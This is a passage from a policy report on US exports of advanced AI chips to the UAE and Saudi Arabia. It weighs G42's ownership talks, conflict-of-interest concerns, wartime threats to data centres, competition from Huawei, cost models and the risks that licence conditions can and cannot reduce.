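The only known progress is talks. In July the *Wall Street Journal* reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported that G42 was in exploratory talks with possible investors to raise billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). The Next Web reported that G42 executives had also discussed selling a majority stake to American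 companies.

No sale had been made public by early December, four months before the deadline. A majority sale would be a large concession, because the UAE would give up ownership of the company that leads its national AI plans. It might still keep control if Sheikh Tahnoun retained special voting rights or the new owners left the management in place. BIS can also extend the approval, so the deadline may be more a way to keep the negotiations moving than a cut-off.

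### The cryptocurrency stake

Before the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 in November 2025, Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in World Liberty. The cryptocurrency company was founded by the families of President Trump and Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy.

Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee argued that the terms were unusually favourable to the Trump family. They counted at least ten policy actions since then that benefited the UAE, including its access to advanced chips, and said these raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

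The man who controls G42 invested in a business of the president's family while the administration was deciding what G42 could buy. That is a conflict of interest even without proof of a bargain. It is much harder to establish whether the money changed any decision. The timing fits the accusation, but the first licence covered only about a third of the chips that G42 had wanted each year, and the July 2026 rule followed months of Emirati support in a war. Just Security says only that the financial ties "may also have helped".

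### War and the redesign of the campus

The war with Iran began in February 2026, and Iran soon fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters.

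In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The video included a purported map of the site. Two sources told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. The location had not been public.

On 11 September Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus, citing six people familiar with the matter. Four of them said that the single 10-square-mile site would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Construction of the first phase would continue, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

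For the later phases, officials were considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those with military data, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert, so those would probably go in the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and north-east. Planners were also adding drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment, and probably also blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

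Spreading the data centres out would make it harder for one attack to disable most of the capacity. It would also give the UAE more sites to defend and connect to the grid, and the United States more places to check for missing chips. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were under "continuous review" to meet the security standards expected of critical infrastructure. It did not say whether the later phases would move.

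## The case for keeping the Gulf on American hardware

The main strategic argument for these sales is about China. It has four premises:

1. Gulf states will build large data centres anyway. Soliman (2026), who supports the sales, wrote in May that the war with Iran had not changed the fundamentals of the Gulf's AI plans.
2. China will supply them if the United States refuses. The White House made this case in its AI Action Plan.
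3. Buyers of American chips and software become hard to dislodge. Soliman's January memo for the Middle East Institute predicted that the Gulf would stay "anchored to the American technology stack" as it grew.
4. Gulf money and energy strengthen American AI. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts Gulf capital among the benefits of the deals.

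The case for keeping the Gulf on American hardware depends mostly on the premise that Chinese companies could fill Gulf orders. If they cannot, Washington can sell fewer chips, or attach stricter conditions, without losing the customer.

### How lock-in works

Nvidia's chips run on CUDA, its own programming platform. Most AI developers work in higher-level tools such as PyTorch, which can in principle run on other chips. But engineers tune the underlying software for one chip family, including the routines that do the heavy arithmetic and the code that splits work among thousands of chips. A company that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to redo much of that tuning on Huawei's platform, test the software again and retrain its staff. AI coding tools are probably reducing the work this takes.

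Cloud contracts also make it harder to leave American suppliers. In 2024 G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's Azure cloud and to move key parts of its infrastructure there, according to Chavez. To leave Azure, G42 would have to move its data and rebuild whatever depends on Azure's own services. The hardware also needs spare parts and software updates from its maker. Suppliers design chips, networking and cooling to work together, so an owner can't easily swap one brand of chip for another in the same rack.

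*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assumes that data centres replace their chips every four years. A site that opens in 2026 would then need new ones around 2030 and 2034. At each replacement, the owner can change supplier, and Washington can refuse the sale if the buyer still needs a licence.

G42's history shows that lock-in has limits. It gave up Huawei equipment when American chips became worth more to it. A rich customer can switch suppliers under enough pressure, and in future that pressure could come from Beijing.

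Lock-in is also weaker for AI models than for chips. Chinese open-weight models run on American processors, so a Gulf state could buy only American hardware and still rely on Chinese models for much of its AI. Humain has already commissioned an Arabic model from the Chinese company MiniMax. An American strategy centred on chips may struggle to counter these cheap, capable models, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026).

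### Would the Gulf build anyway?

State-backed companies have kept building through the war, including at the UAE campus, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Private investors have been more cautious. The Next Web reported that Pure Data Center Group paused its investment decisions in the region.

The war has also made construction harder to pay for and staff. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a prolonged conflict could shrink the Saudi economy by roughly 3% and the Emirati economy by 5%. Foreign executives and engineers may leave, which matters especially in the UAE. Just Security cites a workforce report estimating that only about 15% of the country's AI talent was educated there.

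The Gulf governments would probably build something without American help, but how much they built would depend on the chips they could get. They can supply the land, buildings and power themselves. Chips are most of the cost of an AI data centre, and a 5 GW campus makes little sense without a supplier that can provide enough chips to fill it.

### Could China fill the orders?

In 2025 Huawei planned to roughly double output of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, to about 600,000 in 2026 (Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025)). Across the whole Ascend line, it planned to make up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). Each 910C contains two dies. Actual output may differ from these plans.

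Huawei's 910C performs about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, against about 2,500 trillion for Nvidia's GB300. The 35,000 GB300s in Humain's first licence therefore have the computing power of about 112,000 910Cs, nearly a fifth of Huawei's planned production for the year. The 500,000 chips a year that the UAE reportedly discussed with Washington would match 1.6 million 910Cs, more than two and a half times Huawei's planned production.

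The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar conclusion using assumptions more generous to Huawei. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, it would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. In 2027, that share would fall to 2%, even if Huawei made four million chips.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about Chinese manufacturing. It forecast that SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend chips, would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. It conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026, and estimated that Ascend production needed at most 20,000. But the chips also need advanced memory, so spare factory capacity alone does not mean more finished chips.

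Huawei's exports look tiny by comparison. In mid-2025 it offered a few thousand older 910B chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia. Those it approached included the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, but it found limited interest and closed no deals, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips*. A 910B is about a seventh as fast as a GB300, so 5,000 of them would match about 700 GB300s. In August 2026 Huawei was trying to sell more than 2,000 advanced AI chips for Egyptian government data centres, according to Al-Monitor's *China's Xi to visit Egypt for first time in decade* (2026). Even if all of these were 910Cs, they would equal only about 600 GB300s.

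The 2025 offer is a useful test of the premise. At the time, the Commerce Department had still not approved the chip shipments promised during Trump's Gulf visit (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), yet Gulf buyers did not turn to Huawei. This is not conclusive, because they had good reason to expect American chips soon and buying from Huawei could have ruined their chances. They might have chosen differently if the United States had refused permanently.

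China is a more credible supplier for smaller jobs. Running an existing model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, and Gulf companies have been moving towards applications. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have also spent nearly a decade building data centres and telecom networks across Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, and this infrastructure is still operating, The Week reported. It is unclear how much of the region's AI work runs on it.

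For now, China could not replace American supply at anything near the scale the Gulf wants. That may change if Chinese production grows quickly, so Chavez warns that the United States may be running out of time to form durable partnerships in the region.

### Gulf money in neither camp

Some Gulf investment goes to neither American nor Chinese companies. France and the UAE are pursuing an AI data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion, backed by Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX. MGX recently put more money into a Paris data centre anchored by the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing firm Pasqal. Just Security interprets the last two investments as a sign of interest in keeping options outside the two dominant AI ecosystems.

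Gulf investments such as MGX's Paris campus are only a partial hedge against dependence on American technology. Nvidia is a partner in the campus, so a Gulf investor can rely less on American AI companies while still depending on American chips.

### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

In January 2026 the administration made it easier to sell some of the same technology to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licences for certain advanced chips going to China and Macau. The new policy covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which is from the generation before the GB300.

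Buyers must screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and a qualified third-party laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States. Applicants must also list any remote users with headquarters or a parent company in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, according to the Federal Register (2026).

In the six months from December 2025, American companies applied for licences to sell over 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, BYD and Tencent. BIS approved 879,868 of them, according to documents that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 (Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026)). The Pentagon believed some buyers had links to the Chinese military. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have about the computing power of 350,000 GB300s,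 ten times the amount in Humain's first licence. But some of the approved chips may not have been delivered, and some may be weaker than H200s.

The January rule weakens the case for strict controls on older chips in the Gulf, since a Chinese company that can buy H200s directly has less need to smuggle them through Dubai. Controls on the GB300 still serve a purpose because the rule does not cover that chip.

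The rule could either weaken or strengthen Chinese competition. Supporters can extend the lock-in argument to China and say that sales there keep developers on Nvidia's software and take orders from Huawei. But every H200 that Alibaba buys may free one of Huawei's Ascend chips for export. The size of the applications suggests that Chinese demand far exceeds supply, so for now Huawei probably has few chips to spare. The Council on Foreign Relations opposed H200 sales because they could significantly erode the American lead in AI.

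### What the Gulf adds to American AI

Gulf capital is useful, but there are other sources. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on AI computing this year, mostly from their own profits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Morgan Stanley expects such profits to cover about half of the $2.9 trillion companies will spend on data centres through 2029, leaving a large gap for outside investors. They add that Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's.

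The value of Gulf energy depends on whether American companies are shorter of power or of chips. If they have chips but not enough power to run them, as Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella has complained, a Gulf data centre adds to total computing capacity. If chips are scarcer, each one installed in Abu Dhabi is one fewer in Texas. Energy supply should not stop the current Gulf plans. The UAE campus and Humain's 2030 target total 8 GW, which would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year if run continuously, or 9% of what the six Gulf monarchies generated in 2023.

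The argument that Gulf data centres are cheaper to run is weaker. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared hypothetical 100 MW data centres in the UAE and the United States and found similar total costs. Energy was cheaper in the United States, while construction was cheaper in the UAE. GovAI did not model how long each site would take to connect to the grid.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of a 100 MW data centre with Nvidia's GB200 chips in ten countries, and found that time matters most. Their model covers 12 years of operation plus the value of the business at the end. They assume that the chips rent for an initial price of $10 an hour, that 70% are in use, and that future cash is discounted at about 6% a year. In the United States the data centre is worth about $10 billion. A one-year delay costs $543 million, more than the $441 million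 cost of doubling the electricity price.

Before the war, they estimated, a project took about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, against 24 in the United States. That gave the UAE a small lead, which disappears in both of their war scenarios:

| Scenario | Construction delay | Rise in non-IT construction costs | War insurance, per year | Value of UAE site compared with US site |
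|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital costs | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of capital costs | 7.8% lower |

On a $10 billion project, the UAE's advantage of about $350 million becomes a deficit of $170 million in a short war or $780 million in a long one. A six-month delay costs an American site $353 million. If it costs about the same in the UAE, the delay accounts for about two-thirds of the change in the short-war case.

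The result is sensitive to several inputs:

- **Speed:** If American projects moved nine months faster, the United States would overtake the UAE even without a war.
- **Revenue:** A 5% rise in income increases a site's value by about 8.5%, more than the UAE's whole pre-war advantage. The model assumes equal revenue everywhere, so a Gulf site with better customers could still come out ahead.
- **The 22 months:** This figure relies heavily on Epoch AI's projections for Stargate UAE, which had not visibly opened by early December 2026. It could open as late as March 2027 and still match the estimate.
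- **Insurance:** After the war began, one estimate put the price of Gulf war cover at $5 million for $100 million of protection. That is 5%, ten times the short-war assumption. Prices may have fallen since, but anything close to that for a whole data centre would put the UAE far behind.

The model also discounts cash year by year, so moving a chip purchase across a year boundary can make a delay look cheaper than it is. The model seems roughly right that the UAE had a small speed advantage and that a moderate disruption is enough to remove it, but its exact percentages deserve much less confidence. American companies may still want Gulf sites to serve local customers, attract Gulf investment or insure against delays at home.

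### Risks that licence conditions can reduce

Diversion is the easiest risk to manage. Thirty-five thousand GB300s fill nearly 500 large racks, which inspectors can count. Before the November 2025 approvals, Chavez expected Gulf licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require activity logs, audits and American inspection rights. The actual conditions are confidential.

Remote access is harder to detect because the chips never move. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Licences can require identity checks and usage records. The November 2026 rule will restrict large Chinese customers everywhere, but only from mid-February 2027, after a 90-day delay, according to *Commerce closes loophole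 letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (Inquisitr, 2026). The rule will depend on sellers knowing who their customers are, and a Chinese company could stay below the limit by splitting its work among front companies.

Theft of model weights, the parameters a model learns in training, is more serious. Weights are files, and a thief who copies them once has the model for good. Just Security argues that the July 2026 rule may make weights harder to protect in the UAE because it leaves the US government with less visibility and legal authority there. Companies can encrypt the weights, limit staff access and isolate the servers, and a licence can require these measures. But a licence cannot fully protect against a host government that controls the site and has power over the people who work there. The safest option is to keep the most valuable models out of the Gulf.

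The 2024 Microsoft–G42 partnership is an example of a tighter arrangement. BIS licensed chips for a facility that Microsoft operates inside G42's infrastructure, with restrictions on access and use. The two companies also signed a binding agreement to exclude Chinese customers, with a joint compliance committee, financial penalties and arbitration in London. Microsoft considered a "vault within a vault" to separate the chips and model weights from the rest of the site. As of October 2025, Chavez had found no comparable agreement for Stargate UAE or Humain, and he warned that such projects could become "technically American, but strategically unaligned" without effective oversight.

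### Risks that remain

When a country no longer needs licences, Washington loses its regular chance to ask for something in return. Just Security calls control over compute potentially one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets and argues that the administration gave it away in the UAE. Supporters can reply that unpredictable licensing encourages customers to look for other suppliers. The United States could restore the licence requirement, but this would not remove chips already in the country.

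Large Gulf data centres would also give their hosts influence over the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this to the power of oil exporters, and think that the owner of even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to switch it off. They cite an estimate that AI data centres will use more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. The 8 GW that the UAE and Saudi Arabia plan to build would be up to 8% of that, if both countries finished on time. The dependence would be mutual, since Gulf owners need new chips and model updates from American companies. Licence conditions can decide who operates a data centre, but it would still be on the host state's territory.

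The same paper warns that Gulf governments want AI for surveillance and social control. A licence can forbid particular uses, but American inspectors would struggle to check what a foreign security service does with its own computers. In the UAE, government agencies no longer need a licence. Chavez is more hopeful that the partnerships can build transparency and accountability into the infrastructure. Refusing to export the chips would not prevent surveillance, because much of it can run on older hardware and Chinese companies already sell the tools.

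A licence also cannot protect a data centre from missiles. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States should not spend heavily to bring chip manufacturing home from one dangerous region and then put its data centres in another.

### What supporters and critics want instead

Few of these critics want to stop the sales. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour working with the Gulf, but as part of a wider network of mostly democratic countries. They suggest a negotiated successor to the AI Diffusion Rule that would give members preferential access to chips under shared security rules. Soliman and Chavez are more enthusiastic about the Gulf deals but also want clear, standard conditions that other countries could adopt. Much of the disagreement is about how far to rely on the Gulf and how much oversight to keep.

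The administration is building a network called Pax Silica to secure the AI supply chain. In November 2026, Israel, the UAE and Qatar deepened their cooperation with Washington (Al-Monitor, *Middle East allies sign US AI pact*, 2026).

Congress has considered putting some safeguards into law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly extend export control law to remote use. That month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review chip sales to China and other adversaries much as it reviews arms sales. None of the three singles out the Gulf. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term in early January 2027 will lapse.
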